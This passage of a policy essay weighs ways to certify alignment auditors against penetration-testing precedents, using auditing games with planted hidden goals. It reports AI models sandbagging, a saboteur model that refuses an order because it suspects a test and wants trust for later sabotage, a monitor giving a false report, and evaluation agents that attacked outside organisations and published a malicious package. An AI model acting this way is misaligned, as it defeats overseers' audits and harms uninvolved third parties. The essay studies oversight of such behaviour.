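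Wang and colleagues also audited 163 medical models with planted biases, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients. Success depended heavily on the type of bias, with racial bias the easiest to find and age bias the hardest. Success also correlated with how often a model's written reasoning openly mentioned the bias (rank correlation 0.79). A score in this kind of auditing game therefore partly measures how much the target model's output reveals.

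An adversary can make a planted behaviour harder to find than most natural ones. Taylor and colleagues note that their red team trained models directly to sandbag, so the models never had to reason about deceiving anyone, and auditors couldn't expose them by reading their reasoning. A model that worked out its own strategy might leave more evidence, or it might adapt to the auditors and be harder to catch. Researchers can't yet tell which effect is larger, because they have no set of naturally misaligned models whose hidden behaviour they already know.

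### Repeating a finding

A penetration tester who logs in with a guessed password can usually do it again while the client watches. Alignment auditors can repeat a conversation more easily, because they can run a copy of the model thousands of times without disrupting a working system such as payroll. But the behaviour may be rare. In one of the tests by Treutlein and colleagues, two of the three saboteurs did something flagrant in fewer than 1% of ordinary coding conversations. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of conversations, an auditor would need about 300 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

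Reproducing a finding also proves less in an AI audit than reusing a password does in a penetration test. The researchers found suspicious flaws in the benign models' work too, so a repeatable flaw could be sabotage or an honest mistake, and an auditor has to compare the rate of flaws with a normal model's. A confession produced by honesty steering may also be repeatable but false. The penetration-testing precedent applies fairly well to findings about what a model does, but much less well to findings about why it does it.

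### Agreeing on what counts as a finding

The university study showed that penetration testers disagree more about how severe a flaw is than about whether it exists. Alignment auditors have less of a shared standard for what counts as a flaw. In the sabotage game, one of the benign models gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. It still counted as benign under the rules because the researchers hadn't trained it to sabotage anything, but a client would want to know about the false report. The scoring used by Sheshadri and colleagues has the same problem, because an agent may report a genuine fault in Llama that nobody planted.

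The 2026 experiments used other language models to judge whether an agent's description matched the planted behaviour. None had several human experts judge the same evidence independently, so how often experts would agree is unknown. In a joint exercise in mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and Anthropic said the field still needed to mature and establish best practices.

Researchers disagree about whether scores are the right way to improve auditing. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) argued that they are. AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that great science comes from new concepts, whose results can't be compared numerically with those of the old ones. An examination needs examiners who would give the same answer the same mark, so penetration-tester certification is a weaker precedent here. Limiting the examination to narrow, observable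 behaviours could make the precedent stronger, but would leave out most of what makes hidden goals worrying.

### Targets that notice the test

As of 2026, audits still seem easy to tell from real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how well Petri's conversations pass for real ones. The conversations' "realism win rate" averaged 4.6% in audits for reward hacking (cheating to get a good score), and rose to 32.8% when they gave Petri real instructions, tool descriptions and code to work with. If the measure compares pairs, as its name suggests, 50% would mean that nobody could tell Petri's conversations from real ones.

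An unrealistic test is a problem only if the model behaves differently because of it. Kissane and colleagues found that making the audits more realistic didn't significantly change how often the models cheated, which is mildly reassuring for that behaviour. But when one of the saboteur models at Anthropic was ordered to release another AI model without permission, it reasoned that this might be a test, and that refusing would earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused. Its written reasoning revealed this, but auditors can't always rely on that. The article on Transformer Circuits Thread reports that models can be aware of a test without mentioning it, and that a tool for reading their internal activity can detect this.

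In the earlier example of a clean report, the chance that a flaw remained was 9% with a strong tester and 41% with a weak one. Suppose that the same figures hold for auditors and hidden goals, but that half of the models with hidden goals recognise the audit and behave well throughout. The detection rates then fall by half, to 45% and 15%, and the chances that a goal remains become

strong auditor: 0.5 × 0.55 / (0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5) ≈ 35%

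weak auditor: 0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5) ≈ 46%.

The difference between the two auditors shrinks from about 32 percentage points to about 10.5, so a certificate that identified strong auditors perfectly would be worth about a third as much to a client. A strong auditor would probably design more convincing tests, so the difference would shrink less. Even so, ordinary penetration testing is weakest as a precedent here, because a file server can't recognise a test and change its behaviour. The threat-led tests that financial regulators require are a closer precedent, since the bank's defenders usually don't know that the attack is a test.

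### How quickly methods go out of date

Certificates for CHECK testers last three years, and NCSC reviews its standard annually. Alignment auditing changes much faster. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog lists Petri in October 2025 and its second version, with 70 new scenarios and better ways of keeping a model from noticing the test, in January 2026. AuditBench came out weeks later but tested the original version. In April 2026, *Introspection Adapters* (2026) described an add-on that trains a model to report what it has learned, and it beat every other method on AuditBench. An auditor who passed an examination in March would have learned a ranking of tools that was out of date by the end of April.

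Some techniques stay useful for longer. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues made a model write the user's next message, and with a helper this was still the second-best tool in the original AuditBench comparison. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and the technique revealed this because the users the model invented kept claiming to work at Anthropic. But the technique did little against the AI Security Institute's sandbagging models. Knowing when a technique will fail probably stays useful longer than a ranking of techniques, and it is closer to what an employer would want to test.

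This comparison weakens the precedent for certificates that last for years. British testers objected a decade ago that techniques change faster than a standards document could, and that objection is stronger for AI auditing.

### Practitioners and clients

CREST says it has over 500 accredited member firms. The experiments don't include a count of professional model auditors, but there seem to be few. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that recruiting enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful results was "near-impossible". The teams in the sandbagging game had three or four people each, and Anthropic's sabotage game used the person who normally does the job. A follow-up study of certificate holders would need roughly 50 people in each group to detect a moderate difference, so it may not be feasible for some time.

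The market for alignment audits also differs from the market for penetration tests. A council that hires penetration testers usually knows less about hacking than they do, so a certificate helps it choose between strangers. The clients for alignment audits are mainly the few companies that build advanced models, and they employ some of the best auditors themselves, so they have little need of a certificate to judge competence. Regulators, customers and the public need one more, because they have to decide whether to believe a developer's audit of its own model. The British schemes began in a market with many buyers who couldn't judge what they were buying, so for now the precedent is weaker on this point too. It would become stronger if many companies that don't build models started to buy audits from outside firms.

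### The share of the work that AI agents do

Agents already do most of the searching in the audits described here. In the sabotage game, Petri wrote the scenarios, held the conversations and scored the results. Bowman had two hours for about 2,100 conversations, so he could read only the ones that looked most suspicious. Anthropic used its agents in the audit of Claude 4 in 2025, and AuditBench had no human auditors. The share of real audits that agents carry out across the industry isn't known.

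ARTEMIS's ranking above nine of ten professionals suggests that penetration testing is moving in the same direction, so this difference between the two fields may be temporary. A certificate for individuals assumes that the person's skill determines the result, but in an audit like Bowman's, the result also depends on which scenarios the agent tried and how it ranked them. Agents do remove one obstacle that has limited the evidence on penetration testers. An expert hired to test the same target 16 times would learn the answer, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues could rerun an agent on the same targets, for a total of nearly 900 runs with each set of tools.

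The work left to people is mostly judgement, and its value is hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when agents do research that is hard to supervise, both they and the people checking them may miss the same systematic errors and become confident in a wrong conclusion, even if no agent is dishonest. Bowman could correct Petri's summary because the evidence was in Petri's conversations. If Petri had never tried a coding task, he would have had almost nothing to correct, and the conversations might not have shown that anything was missing.

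## Options for certifying alignment auditors, judged by this record

Security bodies already sell credentials for testing AI systems. These cover the related job of testing whether attackers can break into a system that contains an AI model, whereas an alignment auditor asks what the model might do when nobody is attacking it.

### Credentials on offer in late 2026

OffSec's *AI-300*, a course in AI red-teaming priced from $1,749, leads to a certificate for individuals, the OffSec AI Red Teamer (OSAI). According to the syllabus (OffSec, 2026), students learn to exploit weaknesses in generative AI applications, AI agents, machine-learning pipelines and the infrastructure that supports them.

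Candidates have 24 hours to attack a simulated company network of ten machines and another 24 to write a report. Six machines form two chains that both lead to the domain controller, the server that manages accounts on a Windows network, and a seventh is separate. A machine with an AI weakness is worth 15 points, one with an ordinary weakness is worth 10, and the controller is worth 5. These values add up to the stated total of 100 only if five machines have an AI weakness and two have an ordinary one. A candidate therefore needs at least four of the five AI machines to reach the pass mark of 75.

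The last two machines have no weakness, unlike any machine in the OSCP. But they carry no points, and OffSec tells candidates in advance how many such machines there are, so a candidate who has broken into the other eight can stop without having to argue that the remaining two are secure.

OffSec bans AI chatbots from the OSCP exam, but encourages OSAI candidates to use AI at every stage and warns that those who don't will probably find the exam extremely hard. The OSAI therefore certifies a person working with AI tools. This suits alignment auditing, where agents already do most of the searching, though an employer can't tell how much of the result was the candidate's. The OSAI exam's objectives are all break-ins, so a candidate never has to judge whether a model is deceiving its user.

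CREST, which accredits firms, opened applications in July 2026 from firms that use AI in their own penetration tests. More than 50 members had already begun the process. The requirements cover how a firm governs AI across its business and how it uses AI in testing, which CREST wants to be "controlled, authorised and professionally supervised". Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten firms to be accredited.

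A separate accreditation followed in August for firms that test their clients' AI systems. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that CREST assesses a firm's expertise, methods, governance, tools and the evidence behind its conclusions. Tests must cover the whole system, including prompts, data sources, memory and any software that acts on the model's output. Firms must also hold CREST's ordinary penetration-testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* adds that firms outside CREST's membership may apply.

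Suppose a council lets a chatbot answer residents' emails. A firm with this accreditation should check whether a resident could hide instructions in an email that make the chatbot reveal someone else's records. The firm might never check whether the chatbot misleads residents, without being instructed to, to close their cases faster. A council that reads "AI testing" on the certificate could easily assume the firm had checked for both.

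### What the new rules demand of auditors

Under the law set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California from 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A registered firm must ensure that each audit team members "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" to do the audit competently. It must list any relevant certifications it holds, but doesn't need to have any. A covered audit assesses controls needed to comply with state law, so an open-ended search for hidden goals would probably not count.

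Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act's section on safety frameworks and reports, so an auditor could do this properly without looking for hidden goals in any model.

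The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, published in 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to have adequately qualified independent evaluators test those models. One exception covers developers that searched early for such evaluators and could not appoint any, so a shortage of auditors doesn't stop a release.

None of the three specifies an examination that would prove competence, so regulators and developers have to decide what does. Different evidence would count under each of the options below.

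### A practical examination

An examination could use the same kind of targets as the auditing experiments. The examiners would train hidden behaviours into some models and leave others clean, and candidates would have to identify the altered models and describe what was wrong with them. Including clean models would test whether candidates can recognise a model with no hidden behaviour, which the OSCP, the CRT and the OSAI do not test.

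The best evidence for this option is indirect. Work samples in other jobs predict performance with a validity of about 0.33, but nobody has measured their validity for alignment auditors.

A reliable examination would also have to be very long. Suppose a strong auditor classifies 80% of models correctly and a weak one 60%. With five models and a pass mark of four, the strong auditor would pass 74% of the time and the weak one 34%. Even with twenty models and a pass mark of fourteen, the strong auditor would pass 91% of the time and the weak one 25%.

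At the pace of the AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, auditing twenty models would take one candidate 640 hours, or sixteen working weeks. An examining body could more easily run something like Anthropic's sabotage game, in which candidates judge ready-made conversations. It would test whether candidates recognise sabotage when shown it but, like the CRT, not how well they choose where to look.

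The cost per candidate would be high because there are few candidates. If a fresh set of targets cost £100,000 to train and check (an invented figure) and 40 people sat the examination each year, the targets alone would cost £2,500 per person. The Cyber Scheme charges £1,600 for its whole team leader examination. Reusing the targets would be cheaper, but remembered answers would then help candidates as much as they did in the NCC Group case.

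Candidates could also pass without cheating by recognising how the examiners train their models, rather than by auditing well. Planted behaviours often leave traces that a naturally arising fault might not, and sensible candidates would learn to look for them. Examiners could reduce this problem by planting behaviours in several ways, including slower methods that leave fewer traces.

### Accredited firms and a supervisor who reads their reports

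California has chosen a version of this option. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that the state enacted a law on independent verification organisations on 9 September, the same day as AB 1405. According to the California State Senate's *In The News*, the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to certify organisations that can test frontier AI models.

The strongest part of the CHECK scheme is that NCSC receives most of the firms' reports without waiting for a complaint. Neither AB 1405 nor the Illinois Act gives a supervisor as much access. In California, the auditor gives its report to the client, and the agency may investigate when someone alleges a violation. In Illinois, the developer sends the state a copy after removing trade secrets and anything that might endanger security. Some redaction is reasonable, because a full audit report could show an attacker how to misuse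 the model. But the developer decides what to remove, and it might prefer to keep a failed test private.

AB 1405 improves on CHECK by requiring Californian auditors to keep the documentation supporting their results for at least ten years, whereas CHECK firms may erase their test data once the client has the report. If a model passed an audit in 2029 and was found in 2031 to have been sabotaging its users' code, an investigator could use those records to see whether the auditors had missed an obvious test by never giving it a coding task, or whether it had behaved well when they did. In Illinois, however, a developer may restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying and insist that reviews take place on its premises, which could leave investigators few records to check.

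A supervisor could compare firms by how often they find hidden goals, but only if such goals are common. In the earlier example, half of all targets had a serious flaw, so a strong firm would report one in 45% of its tests and a weak firm in 15%. If only one model in twenty has a hidden goal, those figures fall to 4.5% and 1.5%. Over twenty audits, the strong firm would find nothing 40% of the time and the weak firm 74% of the time. Twenty audits may also take one firm many years, since few companies build advanced models.

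The state's costs would be moderate. The California Senate Appropriations Committee estimated in *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) that an earlier version of the auditor scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 firms registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, enough to deter a small specialist firm. The state could instead pay part of the cost.

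Firm accreditation fails mainly by rewarding good paperwork, which can't reveal a kind of behaviour that the firm never thinks to look for. To find such gaps, the supervisor would have to include a model with a planted behaviour in the firm's ordinary work without telling the firm. NCSC can't easily run an equivalent test on a client's live network, but an AI regulator could do so with a developer's help, because the developer can train a copy of its model to show the behaviour.

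### Rules on scope and conduct

A series of accidents in 2026 shows what conduct rules are for. On 11 July, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber-security evaluation began attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part.

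Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that this happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems.

CHECK's duties on scope, consent, a contactable Primary Team Leader, accidental damage and clean-up are all relevant to these breaches. The victims of the 2026 breaches had not consented, and OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers only after the victim had spoken publicly. A supervisor who was watching the agents' network traffic and had the authority to stop the run would have been much better placed to limit the harm. In Anthropic's case, a proper clean-up would have meant tracing the owners of the 15 systems, none of whom was the client.

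Those duties would need to be adapted for AI auditing. CHECK's rule on scope works because a human tester can read the list of permitted machines and faces prosecution for ignoring it. A model may misinterpret the list or go beyond it to complete its task. The duty therefore has to fall on whoever builds the test environment, who should confirm before each run that the agents can't reach anything outside it.

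If an outside evaluator set up the environment, its lead would be responsible in the way a Primary Team Leader is. If the developer's own staff set it up, the developer would be both client and tester, and no outsider would be in a position to object. This arrangement needs an external check more, but penetration-testing schemes offer little guidance on it because they assume the client and tester are separate organisations.

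Illinois has reporting rules, but they might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. The Act's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. The exclusion makes sense because auditors provoke deception as part of their work, and a duty to report each instance would discourage them from looking. But a breach of a third party's system is different, and a conduct code for auditors could require them to report one even if nobody was hurt.

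Conduct rules cost less than examinations, and outsiders can check many of them from contracts and logs. California's registry will include several on independence. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, and firms may not assign anyone who worked for the client on the subject of the audit in the previous twelve months. The drawback of the second rule is that many of the best auditors work for developers, so some of the people most likely to find a fault would have to wait a year before looking for it.

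Conduct rules can also make an audit less informative. The safest test environment has no connection to the outside world, but a model may infer from the isolation that it is being tested. Auditors could keep the environment sealed and fill it with convincing imitations of outside services. Conduct rules don't require them to do this well, so a firm could follow every rule and still find nothing.

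### Several independent teams

Hiring more than one team is the only option here that could directly raise coverage even if no one knows which team is best. It helps less if the teams miss the same things.

Suppose that each team finds any given flaw with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The share of flaws that n teams find between them is

1 − 0.7ⁿ.

Now suppose that half of all flaws are invisible to everyone with the same training, and that each team finds any of the rest with probability 0.6. One team still finds 30%, but n teams find

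0.5 × (1 − 0.4ⁿ),

which can never exceed half. The last two columns of the table return to the client who receives only clean reports, when half of all targets have a serious flaw.

| Teams | Flaws found, independent teams | Flaws found, teams trained alike | Chance a flaw remains, independent teams | Chance a flaw remains, teams trained alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 41% | 41% |
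| 2 | 51% | 42% | 33% | 37% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% | 26% | 35% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% | 14% | 34% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% | 3% | 33% |

When teams are trained alike, most of the benefit of adding teams comes from the second, and almost none comes after the third. Training teams differently helps more than adding teams. If two teams each find 30% of flaws and come from separate traditions with unrelated blind spots, together they find 1 − 0.7² = 51%, slightly more than five teams trained alike.

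The university penetration test provides evidence for both patterns. The testers' findings overlapped little, but all ten gave up on one old Dell device. Anthropic's parallel investigator agents also seemed to share blind spots.

A client can't measure shared blind spots by comparing reports. Ecologists estimate how many fish a lake holds by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Applied to two audit reports, this method multiplies the number of flaws each team found and divides by the number both found. If a system has 100 flaws and two independent teams find 30 each, they will have about 9 in common, and the estimate is 30 × 30 / 9 = 100, the correct total. But if the teams were trained alike and can see only the same 50 flaws, they will have about 18 in common, and the estimate is 50. The client would think the teams had found most of the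 flaws when they had found fewer than half.

Using more teams also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of five teams wrongly flags a clean model one time in ten, at least one will do so 41% of the time. The client could act only when at least two teams agree, which cuts false alarms to 8% but also lowers the chance of catching a real hidden goal from 83% to 47%. Penetration testers have less of this problem because a successful break-in is proof of a vulnerability. In the sandbagging game, the auditors initially flagged all three harmless models, so the problem may be severe for alignment audits.

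The price rises with the number of teams. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in credits for running AI models, according to the California State Senate news item. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. Five investigations on that scale would cost $2 million in computing alone, and five teams that all relied on one developer's models might well miss the same problems. A client who wants variety should ask which models a team's agents run on, as well as where its people trained.

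### Payment by results

A developer could pay auditors only for hidden behaviour they find and prove. The developer would not need to require a certificate, because weak auditors should stay away if they expect to lose money.

Suppose an audit costs £20,000 to carry out and the prize for finding a hidden goal is £100,000. If half of all models have a hidden goal, a strong auditor who finds it nine times in ten expects to win £45,000 on average, and a weak one who finds it three times in ten expects to win £15,000. Only the strong auditor should take the job, and the same holds for any prize between about £44,000 and £133,000.

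If only one model in twenty has a hidden goal, even the strong auditor would need a prize of about £444,000 to cover its costs. Most audits would pay nothing, which small firms couldn't survive for long. The client could solve this by planting behaviours in copies of the model and paying for each one the auditor finds. Auditors would have a steady income, and the client would learn what share of the planted behaviours each auditor caught. But auditors, like examination candidates, would have an incentive to specialise in finding planted behaviours.

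Related work suggests other problems. Bug-bounty hunters can abandon a hard target for an easier one, and more productive code reviewers also tended to make more false reports. An auditor who is paid per finding has a reason to keep rewording a prompt until the model says something alarming, then report that output as one of the model's goals. Somebody has to decide which claims deserve payment, and experts may not agree. If the developer decides, it has a financial reason to reject claims.

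Illinois rules out prizes for finding problems in its statutory audits, because the General Assembly barred developers from making any payment, or its amount, depend on an audit's results. The ban is obviously meant to stop developers from paying for favorable results, but its wording would also cover prizes for unfavorable ones. A developer could still offer prizes outside the annual audit, or a regulator could fund them. Outside funding would also remove the developer's incentive to reject claims.

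### No credential for now

Governments and industry bodies could also wait for better evidence before creating any credential for alignment auditors. Much of the record supports waiting. Nobody has shown that certificates predict coverage, even in penetration testing, and auditing methods change so fast that a syllabus could be out of date before the first exam. The developers who buy most audits can also judge auditors without a credential.

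A premature credential could do harm as well as waste money. TRUSTe's seal went disproportionately to untrustworthy websites, and a weak credential could likewise reassure the public about a model whose developer had hired the most lenient certified auditor. It could also keep unusual people out of auditing. If the several-teams calculation is roughly right, training every auditor for the same examination would make a second opinion less valuable.

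The case against waiting is that annual audits begin in Illinois in 2028, and somebody will have to decide what "demonstrated competence" means. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complain that the Illinois statute "describes a profession that does not exist". New firms would also struggle to show the experience the law requires, which favours firms already working for developers.

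If no credential for alignment auditing exists, clients will probably use the nearest one from another field, perhaps without anyone having checked whether it is relevant. They could ask for the OSAI, CREST's accreditation or an accountancy licence. California's AB 1405 already treats licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards as meeting its rules on independence and competence. Those standards require competence, but they weren't written for people who investigate language models.

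Waiting also delays the evidence that would justify acting, because without a list of auditors, their methods and their past conclusions, researchers in 2030 will be no better able than they are now to say which auditors find more problems. California's registry could supply part of that list without certifying anyone's skill. Auditors must describe the basis for any claims about how accurate or reliable their protocols are, though they may remove trade secrets. The agency must state prominently that registration isn't an endorsement.

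Waiting therefore makes most sense for an examination of individual skill, where the evidence is weakest and testing the wrong thing would do the most harm. It makes much less sense for record-keeping or rules about damage to third parties. More skilled auditors would not have helped the companies breached in 2026 if those auditors had left open the same way out of the test environment.
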